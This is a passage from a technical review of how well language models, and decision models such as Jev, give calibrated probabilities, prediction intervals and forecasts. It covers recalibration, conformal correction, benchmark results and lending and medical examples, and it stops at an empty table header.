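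Some prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, and the scenes have no true probabilities to show how much discount is right. In some set-ups, though, the hearsay wording also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend. Loan files mix facts the lender has checked with claims the applicant has made, so a small change in how a clerk or template phrases them could shift the score.

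Jhang also found that single estimates cluster at the ends of the scale. Asking for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average cut the share of answers at the extremes by 7 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, it also reduced how much the new sentence changed the probability, by up to 14 points. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports a similar benefit from asking for a probability for every possible answer instead of one confidence figure.

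Language models are less reliable when they express probabilities in words than when they give numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn expressions of probability into percentages. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. They put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and their values for it varied more than for any other expression. A credit memo in which a model calls default "possible" therefore gives the lender almost no information about the risk.

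### How many labelled cases recalibration needs

The usual reply is that ranking cases well is the hard part and recalibration can correct the probabilities. If a language model's scores are all too high or all too low, recalibration needs only one parameter, a shift in the log-odds. Stated probabilities are closer to observed frequencies than token probabilities, but token probabilities usually rank cases slightly better, and recalibration can correct their values. An organisation that has labels and can see the token probabilities should recalibrate them instead of using stated probabilities.

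Estimating the correction takes many cases when the outcome is rare. In a sample of 100 loans with a 4% default rate, only about four default, which leaves the overall odds of default uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction at the 95% level. With 500 loans and about 20 defaults, the factor is still about 1.6, so a borrower with a recalibrated risk of 7% could be well below a 10% threshold or above it.

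In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) measured how recalibration affected predictions for simulated patients whose true risks were known. The study tested tabular foundation models and a penalised logistic regression, not language models. With 500 training patients and an outcome rate of 10%, TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks were off by 0.015 on average. A two-parameter correction fitted on 100 further patients raised the error to 0.035, while one fitted on 500 kept it about the same or lowered it slightly. Isotonic regression, another correction method, gave the largest errors with both sample sizes.

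A correction adds noise, so it helps only if the original error is larger than that noise. If a language model's probabilities are off by 0.2, a correction based on only 100 cases would probably improve them, though they would still be rough.

Smaller samples can be enough to recalibrate a different kind of probability, the chance that a model has picked the right label. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested this on Laya, a small decision model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option on a list. They sorted the questions into four groups by type and number of options, and fitted one temperature to each. Ten labelled questions per group cut the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.089. Platt scaling needed about 20 per group to reach a similar ECE, and isotonic regression about 80. Laya's most likely answer was right about 69% of the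 time, so even ten questions included both right and wrong answers, whereas ten loans would usually include no defaults.

### Subgroups, tied scores and new populations

Khan and Misri's results by question group also show how an average can hide errors. Laya's ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073, which looks acceptable. But Laya was 22 points too confident on questions with 12 options and 5 points too cautious on questions with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled out. Using a single temperature for all the questions raised the ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections.

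When the cases are people, the same problem becomes one of fairness. In the census tests, the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were 0.17 lower on average than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for the tuned Yi 34B and smaller for the other models. A single correction curve leaves such a gap in place because it uses only the score. Separate curves for each group would remove it, and *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits one for each diagnosis. However, separate curves multiply the number of labelled cases needed by the number of groups, and the law may forbid a lender to fit them by race.

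Recalibration cannot break ties either, so it would not have helped the leading models catch Visa's rare events at the required false-positive rate.

A correction also goes out of date. Ebrahim applied models developed on one group of patients to another group in which the outcome was more or less common. In a stroke trial, 80% of patients in the first group and 55% in the second had died or needed daily help, and every model had an average error of 0.20 to 0.22. A correction fitted on 500 patients from the new group reduced the error to between 0.014 and 0.023, so recalibration works, but it has to be repeated with recent outcomes whenever the population changes. For a language model, a new prompt or a new version from the supplier has the same effect as a new population. Khan and Misri fitted corrections to 33 versions of Laya. The corrections helped 31 versions when the test questions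 came from the same datasets as the labelled questions, but only 21 when the test questions came from a different dataset.

### Labels can also train a fitted model

Reliable recalibration takes 500 labelled cases, far more than a fitted model needs to outperform a zero-shot language model. In the tests by Grushina and colleagues, 16 were enough. Recalibrating the language model would not reverse this, because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The lender can use its labels either to recalibrate the language model or to fit a model that ranks cases better.

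The fitted model needs checking too. Ebrahim found that even with 3,000 patients, the penalised regression, TabPFN-3.5 and one other foundation model met his standard for calibration in 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome rate was 10% or 30%. At a rate of 3%, they met it in 35% to 50%. Small risks are hard to estimate from few events with any method, and anyone who tries to recalibrate a language model will face the same problem.

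Language models do not automatically outperform statistical models on text. Khan and Misri trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, using about 2,800 labelled texts, and it classified between 84% and 91% of the questions correctly on four of their test sets. Laya as released classified between 58% and 74% correctly on the same sets. A language model with further training on those texts usually beat the regression, but the texts were synthetic and a language model had labelled them, which may have made the task unusually easy for both.

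Recalibrating a language model makes most sense when the useful information is in free text and there are too few labelled cases to train a model to interpret it, as in the industrial datasets that Grushina and colleagues tested. A lender with 500 finished loans recorded in ordinary columns doesn't have this reason to use a language model, and should fit a statistical model first. It should keep the language model's recalibrated score only if that score does better on loans that weren't used to train or recalibrate either model.

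## Are decision models, trained to return probabilities, better calibrated?

Correcting an ordinary language model's probabilities takes labelled cases, often hundreds. Since September 2026, companies have offered decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The maker of the first one, Jev, describes its probabilities as already calibrated. Independent tests partly support this claim for questions whose answers are in the text. There is much less evidence on future events, such as loan defaults, and it is less encouraging.

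### From Jev to the Decisions API

A request to a decision model contains a record, such as a loan file or an email, and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three question types that Jev accepts. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice question returns a probability for each option on a list, and a score question places the record on a scale whose levels the user describes. A lender could send one application and ask whether it mentions a job loss, which type of loan it concerns, and how complete the income evidence is.

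The start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev on 15 September 2026. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked on training methods at OpenAI. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls Jev a "System One" model, after psychology's term for fast, intuitive thinking. OpenAI announced its Decisions API two weeks later and opened it to all developers on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and answers up to ten times faster than Luna does through the usual interface, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) also lists Microsoft-Decision-1 and Cloudflare's Clef as decision models. Programmers have built open versions too, such as Laya, which Khan and Misri tested, and Kev, which is based on the open Qwen models. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports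 that JevBench, a public benchmark, lists more than 60 community models.

According to Willison (2026), in *Release*, Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, the Decisions API costs $0.10, and neither charges for output. A million loan files of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42 with Jev and $100 with the Decisions API. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争*, reports about 150 milliseconds for the Decisions API. Both are fast enough for loan applications but far too slow for the 2-millisecond fraud checks that Tanna and colleagues describe.

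### How a decision model scores the allowed answers

Cruz and colleagues got a risk score from two answer letters by dividing the weight on one by the weight on both. Li and Wagle extend this method to lists of any length. They number the options, start the model's reply with an opening bracket, and compute the probability of each number followed by a closing bracket. Suppose the list has 77 options, the probability of "1" is 0.3, the probability that "2" follows is 0.5, and the probability that the bracket then closes is 0.9. Option 12 has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135. Dividing each option's weight w by the total gives its probability:

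$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here x is the record and the question. The closing bracket keeps option 1 separate from option 12. The program can compute all the weights in a few steps because all the possible answers are known in advance.

This method always returns an answer from the list, with probabilities that add up to 1. Jev can still put a high probability on a wrong answer, so Almeida's claim that it "can't" hallucinate is true only in the sense that it can't invent an answer that isn't on the list.

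Li and Wagle applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, without training it further. It answered 81.4% of the 231 public questions in JevBench correctly, with an ECE of 0.057. The same approach did much worse in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), where eleven open models sorted bank customers' messages into 20 categories with an average ECE of 0.251. The models favoured certain letters and list positions regardless of the message. Correcting both biases reduced the ECE only to 0.223, while fitting a temperature on labelled messages reduced it to 0.088.

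### Training for calibrated decisions

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The name suggests a reward based on a proper scoring rule, and developers of open decision models use such rules. With several options, the Brier penalty adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome. If the true probabilities are q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

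$$\sum_k\left[q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2\right]=\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2+\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$$

As with a yes-or-no outcome, the expected penalty is lowest only when the reported probabilities are the true ones. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes two open models trained on a mixture of this penalty and the logarithmic score.

Such training does not improve calibration everywhere. Li and Wagle trained their models on the logarithmic score, with a penalty to keep other behaviour unchanged. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B only on sorting customer requests, its ECE on JevBench rose from 0.057 to 0.134. Adding reasoning questions and long documents to the training data limited the rise to 0.013. With the same mixture, Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model that was much worse calibrated to begin with, improved from 0.278 to 0.118.

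The choice of training questions also limits what the model can learn. If the answer to every training question is in the text, each answer's true probability is 0 or 1. The model then learns to be confident when it has probably read the text correctly, but it does not learn how often borrowers with similar files default.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, architecture or exact reward. Without seeing the data, outsiders cannot tell whether it included uncertain outcomes. The reward matters because Bereket and Leskovec found that training with a proper scoring rule still produced severe overconfidence when the algorithm rescaled the rewards. TypeSafe's evaluation compared Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, which cannot show whether Jev's probabilities match what is true.

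### Calibration on 37 public datasets

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests without labelled examples, for less than $10. They put the same questions to two ordinary open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities of the allowed answers. The table shows the ECE for each type of question.

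| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list (22 datasets) | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question (8 datasets) | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| A yes/no question for each of many labels | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev was well calibrated on choices overall, but its ECE averaged 0.061 across datasets because its calibration was much worse on a few of them. On single yes/no questions, its probabilities of yes were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when 51.8% of the answers were yes.

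The errors were larger when a request asked about many labels at once. One dataset asks which of 28 emotions each online comment expresses, and usually only one or two apply. In such tasks, Jev's probability of yes averaged 20.9%, five times the observed rate of 4.1%. Jev answers each question separately, so the rarity of yes among the other answers cannot influence it. A question about default resembles this case more than the single yes/no questions, where about half the answers were yes.

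Jev still ranked cases well on some of these tasks. On a set of unfair clauses in online terms of service, its average AUC was 0.994. Using 1,000 labelled examples to choose a threshold for each label raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

Across the 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question, Jev's average ECE was 0.074, about the same as the 0.075 of Qwen, a good open model not trained specifically for calibrated decisions. Jev was better calibrated than Gemma.

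Memorised answers may also have helped Jev. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others, while both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy ones. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw the questions during training. A model that has seen the answers can be confident and right, and will look well calibrated on those questions.

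### What the first 28 papers found

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September, 22 of which tested Jev. Only five compared a decision model with the answer probabilities of an ordinary language model, and none showed that the special interface itself makes answers more accurate. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

Jev's calibration varied from task to task. In a test on social-science texts, Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev was better calibrated than most language models that state their confidence, but worse than the best three. Some cheap language models became better calibrated than Jev after fitting a single temperature.

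Rafe and Das compared Jev's answers about crash reports with 2,416 human judgments. Its probabilities implied a yes rate of 4.8%, but the human rate was 2.7%. The calibration slope was 1.63, so the probabilities were also too close together. Recalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

Rafe and Das also found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest score is 0.01. An insurer or lender could accept that minimum if its typical risks are around 5%, but a card issuer could not, because its typical risks are far lower.

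An average can again hide errors that cancel out. In a test on spotting misbehaviour by AI systems, Jev's ECE was 0.047 over all the data, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Jev's average probability was above the base rate on some benchmarks and below it on the rest. A lender serves one population, so the median is the better guide to the calibration error it would see.

All of these papers appeared within nine days of Jev's release and tested essentially the same version. Twelve of the 27 that evaluated a model gave no confidence interval or significance test for their main results.

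### When the wording of a rule changes

Models may have memorised the answers to public benchmarks, so *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that generate new cases and compute the right answers from stated rules. One rule sets the priority of a customer's message from 0 to 4. A request for action starts at 1 if nothing is blocked and no money is at stake. Anger and an enterprise account each add a point, so an angry enterprise customer's request to change an email address gets a 3.

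Jev followed this rule better than the other decision models tested. But when Sharma and colleagues tested fair paraphrases of the rule, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points depending on the wording. The accuracy of the three Kev models varied by 12 to 18 points. Wordings written to mislead reduced Jev's accuracy further.

Sharma and colleagues compared each model's ECE with the error expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model on the same number of cases. Nearly every model's ECE was higher than that on nearly every question, often several times higher. Jev was underconfident on all the main questions about customer messages and phishing emails, but overconfident when classifying the intent behind possibly harmful requests. As with Laya, a single correction would make one of these errors worse.

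Deußer and colleagues found the opposite overall, with Jev's choice probabilities too high on 20 of 22 datasets. Both results can hold if Jev's confidence varies less than its accuracy. Jev is right more often than its confidence suggests on the generated questions, many of which have clear answers, and less often on the public datasets, which include noisy labels and hard judgments.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the customer's account type from the messages, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A model should then give each level a probability of about 0.5. Jev still gave its preferred level 0.89 on average, while the Kev models gave theirs between 0.28 and 0.51. A lender would face a similar problem if Jev were just as confident about applications with missing information.

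### When using the probabilities costs more

These errors matter most when software acts on the probabilities. Suppose setting a priority one level too low has a loss of 2 and setting it one level too high has a loss of 1. If a model gives 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 3, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 for choosing level 3, so the software should choose level 3. But if level 2 is actually right 95% of the time and level 3 the other 5%, the expected loss is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for level 2 and 0.95 for level 3.

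Sharma and colleagues measured this effect on 500 messages, using the same costs. The table gives the cost per 10,000 decisions when the software takes the model's top answer and when it uses all the probabilities to minimise expected cost.

| Model | Top answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion weights | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion weights | 8,980 | 5,000 |
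| Kev, 0.8 billion weights | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using Jev's probabilities instead of its top answers doubled the cost of its mistakes. Probabilities helped the two smallest Kev models because their top answers were often wrong, and even rough probabilities did better. On phishing emails, Sharma and colleagues counted a missed attack as 20 false alarms, so software should flag any email with a risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's probabilities were so cautious that this rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were attacks.

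### Do the probabilities add up?

Measuring calibration requires comparing probabilities with outcomes, but we can check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent without knowing any outcomes. For example, the probability that a loan defaults and the probability that it does not must add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For every label, they asked in separate requests whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, using both Qwen's token probabilities and the probabilities it stated.

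| | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

Jev was clearly more consistent than Qwen's token probabilities. Qwen's stated probabilities were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but when they were, they were off by much more. Jev's inconsistency was about five times what the small random differences between repeated requests would produce.

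Errors of this size can change a decision. If Jev put the risk of default at 0.12 and the chance of no default at 0.94, the two would sum to 1.06. The first answer implies a 12% risk and the second a 6% risk, which fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold.

Jev also tended to agree too readily with statements about a single label. When it was asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A choice question forces the total to 1, but the probability of a label then differed from its yes/no answer by an average of 0.09. It is not obvious which form is better. In one experiment that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking about each option separately and rescaling the answers to add up to 1 gave much better calibration than a choice question.

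Consistency tests need no labelled cases, so a lender can run them before any of its loans have finished. But passing them proves little about calibration, because a model that gave every borrower a 50% chance of default and a 50% chance of repayment would pass.

### Answers in the text and outcomes in the future

Most of this evidence comes from questions that a careful reader could answer from the text. Sharma and colleagues computed their labels from stated rules, and most of the papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed used tasks such as classifying documents and judging answers. When a model gives a probability of 0.8 on such a question, the uncertainty comes from its reading of the text. But whether a borrower will default remains uncertain even after a perfect reading of the loan file.

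When Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry messages to 80%, Jev's answers shifted to match without any adjustment, because anger is visible in each message. But if a recession doubled the default rate from 4% to 8%, applications written before the recession could look exactly the same, and a model that reads only the application would give them the same scores.

In Deußer and colleagues' results, Jev was poorly calibrated on two tasks where the text does not settle the answer. In one dataset, the emotion labels are noisy because they come from hashtags that writers attached to their posts. Jev's ECE there was 0.279, the worst among the choice questions. In the other, Jev judged whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void, as 4.9% of them were. Its AUC was a respectable 0.784, but its ECE was 0.264, against 0.070 for Qwen. Neither task is a forecast, but both require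 probabilities that reflect how often something is true of similar cases, as a risk score does.

Few tests compare decision models' probabilities directly with outcomes. Both decision models in Visa's test had zero recall, and one model's scores were about 50 points too high on average. KalshiBench, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found systematic overconfidence on questions about prediction-market events that happened after the models' training data ended, but it tested ordinary language models. Other tests, including JevRisk, cover credit, insurance and clinical tasks.

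The evidence supports lenders using a decision model to answer questions about what a file contains, such as whether it mentions a recent job loss, once they have checked a sample of its answers. If they also ask it for the probability of default, they should treat the number as a raw score, keep the wording of the question the same, and recalibrate on their own finished loans before applying a threshold or setting a price.

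## How good are language models' estimates of quantities?

Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers, but many decisions need an amount, such as the cost of a repair, next month's demand for a product or the number of patients who will need a bed. A single best guess is seldom enough. Suppose a shop loses $4 for each customer it turns away and $1 for each unit it fails to sell. It should stock the amount that demand has an 80% chance of staying below, because 4/(4+1) = 0.8. To find that amount, the shop needs to know how far demand could stray from the best guess.

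### Coverage and the Winkler score

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true amount with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does, so 90% intervals should have coverage of about 90%. Coverage is a poor measure on its own, because a forecaster can get 90% coverage with useless ranges by making nine out of ten extremely wide and the tenth extremely narrow.

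The Winkler score also penalises width. If the interval runs from L to U, its stated probability is 1 − α and the true amount is y, the score is

$$S=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,0)$$

and lower is better. If demand turns out to be 150, a 90% interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while one from 80 to 160 scores 80. Raising U by one unit always costs 1, and it saves 2/α when the amount lies above U. It is therefore worth doing only while the chance of a higher amount exceeds α/2, or 5% for a 90% interval. The same holds for L, so the expected score is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true 5% and 95% points. This makes the Winkler score a proper scoring rule for ranges.

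### FermiEval

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested the ranges that language models state. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, with half used for fitting corrections and half for testing. The questions include how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10¹³) and how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (10¹¹). The answers are powers of ten, and the models had to give both ends of their ranges as powers of ten too.

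The main test used three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model. On average, their 99% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence levels hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer reflects only a random slice of the possibilities the model could consider. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a "90%" interval covers 0.90 × 0.65 = 59% and a "99%" interval covers 64%, which is close to what they observed. They prove that, if this explanation is right, asking the same question many times and combining the extreme ends of the answers would correct the coverage. They report no test of this method, and a 99% interval would take hundreds of answers per question.

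They tested two other corrections. The first reads the token probabilities of the possible exponents and collects the most likely ones until their total probability reaches the target. This raised GPT-4o mini's coverage to between 85% and 90% without any labelled cases, but worsened the Winkler score of 90% intervals. The second, conformal correction, uses the models' errors on questions with known answers. It brought all three models close to the stated coverage and cut the average Winkler score by 59% for 99% intervals, from 293 to 119, and by 25% for 90% intervals.

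### A conformal correction from ten past errors

Conformal correction measures how far the truth fell outside each past interval:

$$s_i=\max(L_i-y_i,\;y_i-U_i)$$

The error is negative if the truth was inside the interval. With n past cases, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest, takes the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

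Suppose an insurer asked a language model for 90% ranges on the cost of ten repairs and now knows the final costs. The errors are −40, −25, −20, −15, −10, −5, 20, 45, 90 and 150, so only six of the ten ranges contained the cost. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the correction is the largest error, 150. A new range of 400 to 600 becomes 250 to 750. For 80% coverage, k is 9, so the correction is 90 and the range becomes 310 to 690.

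The method needs no assumption about how the model produces its ranges. If the new repair resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the largest old error is 10/11, or 91%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 old repairs, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

The guarantee holds only on average over all repairs, so ranges for one type of vehicle could still be too narrow. It also fails if repair costs jump after the ten cases. This version adds the same 150 to the range for a scratched door and the range for a wrecked engine, so some versions scale the correction to the width of each range.

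### Do newer models give better ranges?

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 amounts that news articles later reported, such as the silver market's supply deficit for 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the reported amount, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, but GPT-5.4 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.1, and its ranges had a worse Winkler score. Most models covered more than 80% of amounts between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of amounts above 100,000. When the prompt did not state the 90% target, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68%.

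*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found far lower coverage for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. The wording may explain part of this, because an example prompt uses the phrase "95% confidence interval". For a large survey, that usually means the small error from sampling people, and the models may have given that instead of their own uncertainty. But their estimates were also poor on health questions about percentages, where the median estimate was 18% and the true median was 40%.

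Conformal correction restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. Hobor and colleagues describe them as growing two to five times wider, but their formula adds two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times wider. A range of 15% to 21% would then cover at least 6% to 30%.

Longer reasoning does not reliably help. Qin and Andriushchenko found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across models.

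Access to data and code did not solve the problem either. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented datasets and asked for estimates such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. Only 39% of their more than 2,200 95% intervals contained the true value, and every model fell short of 95%. In 60% of the failed numerical answers, the estimate was within 25% of the truth but the interval missed it. Failed and successful answers mostly used the same standard statistical formulas. Many of the datasets had deliberately noisy measurements, which make it harder to compute an interval with the correct coverage.

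These tests use different questions, so their coverage figures cannot show a trend from 2025 to 2026. Newer models estimate amounts better, but their ranges are still too narrow. A user should assume this until past cases show otherwise.

### Forecasting numerical series

Many quantities come in series, such as hourly electricity demand or weekly sales. Purpose-built alternatives to language models for forecasting them include time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and forecast a new one without refitting.

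*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared them with language models on 37,665 tasks from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, outside factors had changed several times, and the model had to forecast the effect of one more change. Sometimes this change repeated an earlier one, and sometimes it went beyond anything in the history. Simulation makes it possible to check these forecasts, because a real sales record shows demand only at the prices the shop charged. The table gives each model's skill, which is the percentage by which its error was lower than the error from repeating the last value.

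| Model | All tasks | Repeated changes | New changes | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 50.3 | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 84.3 | 42.6 | 355 |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6 | about 75 | about 42 | 0.42 |
| TS-ICL | 61.3 | 80.4 | 23.6 | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 42.9 | 65.0 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| Linear regression | 26.2 | 49.0 | −6.7 | 0.002 |

The language models beat every purpose-built model overall, including the best one, t0-gamma, which had a skill of 64.5%. But t0-gamma did better on the hardest tasks. When five factors moved to new values at once, its skill was 27%, compared with 19% for Claude and 15% for Gemini.

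XGBoost and the regression could have been much stronger. Ashok and colleagues did not tune either model, and both predicted the value at each moment only from the outside factors at that moment. A forecasting team would normally also include recent values and the time of day. So the result is good evidence against the foundation models but weak evidence against a well-built statistical model.

The benchmark also computes the effect of each factor exactly, whereas real sales are noisy. Noise may be a particular problem for language models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a paper subtitled "Small Noise Can Break Large Models". The language models also gave only a median, because asking for many points of the distribution caused formatting failures. The shop that needs the 80% point of demand would still have to get it some other way.

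Language models are too slow for many uses. Forecasting 50,000 products one after another would take Claude 156 days and t0-gamma 36 minutes. It is faster to have a numerical model make the baseline forecast and language-model agents adjust it for business events, as in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026).

### Events that happen only once

Some decisions depend on an event with no close precedent, such as whether a regulator will approve a particular merger or a supplier will open its new factory by March. There are no similar cases to fit a regression to, and most of the useful information is in news and reports. A language model can read those and draw on what it learned in training. The main alternatives to using one are human forecasters, prediction markets and the past frequency of some broader class of events.

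Human forecasters are strong competition for language models. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended.

| Forecast | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
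| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, stated probability | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| The same with Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| The same with the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

The crowd had an advantage because people could follow the news while a question was open, but the models had only the question and their training. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a newer model with a search tool would probably do better. Still, the gap in AUC is too large for recalibration to close.

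The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is the correction that Dai and colleagues propose. A small language model reads the question and the first model's forecast, then returns a distribution over the event's probability instead of a single number. In its simplest form, this is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is the corrected forecast:

$$\hat p=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.07. Scoring them on a yes-or-no outcome cannot distinguish them, because the expected penalty depends only on the mean. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. Because the calibrator takes the question as input, it can change how cases are ranked, which Platt scaling cannot do. The width of its distribution predicted forecasting errors better than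 the models' stated confidence.

The calibrator's gain over Platt scaling is small on the main test but larger on new data. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. The calibrator's Brier score was still 0.228, close to the 0.25 that results from answering 50% to every question.

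Newer models can still be far too confident about unusual events. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. The model was more likely to choose problems whose chances it overestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random list. A manager who asks a model to pick the most promising projects creates the same bias.

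If a heavily traded prediction market covers the event, its price is a better starting point than a language model's forecast. Otherwise, the language model's estimate is most useful when there are no comparable cases, and a few such cases can be just as informative. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found that older models' estimates of statistics such as average salaries were about as informative as five real samples, so these estimates may serve as a starting assumption in a statistical model.

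An organisation can check a model's calibration only over many events. It can ask the model for the probabilities of several hundred unrelated events that resolved after the model's training data ended, without letting it search later news, and compare those probabilities with the outcomes.

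## What do tests in medicine show?

Hospitals keep tables of each patient's laboratory values, vital signs and diagnosis codes, as well as notes by doctors and nurses. Medical studies of language models disagree largely because some used the tables and others used the notes. Fitted models usually outperform language models on tables, as they do outside medicine. Recent language models do much better with notes, but few studies have checked whether their probabilities are accurate.

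### Boosted trees against GPT-4

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared boosted trees with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. The two tasks were to predict whether a patient would leave Vanderbilt University Medical Center within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient at a Boston hospital would go to intensive care within 24 hours of admission.

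The researchers tested the language models on 1,500 random cases from each dataset. For discharge, the models received demographic data and 15 measures from the audit log, which records how staff use a patient's file. For intensive care, they received age, race, means of arrival, vital signs and the number of earlier stays. Neither task used notes. In some runs, the prompt also included five similar cases with their outcomes.

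| Model | Discharge AUC | Discharge Brier score | Intensive care AUC | Intensive care Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
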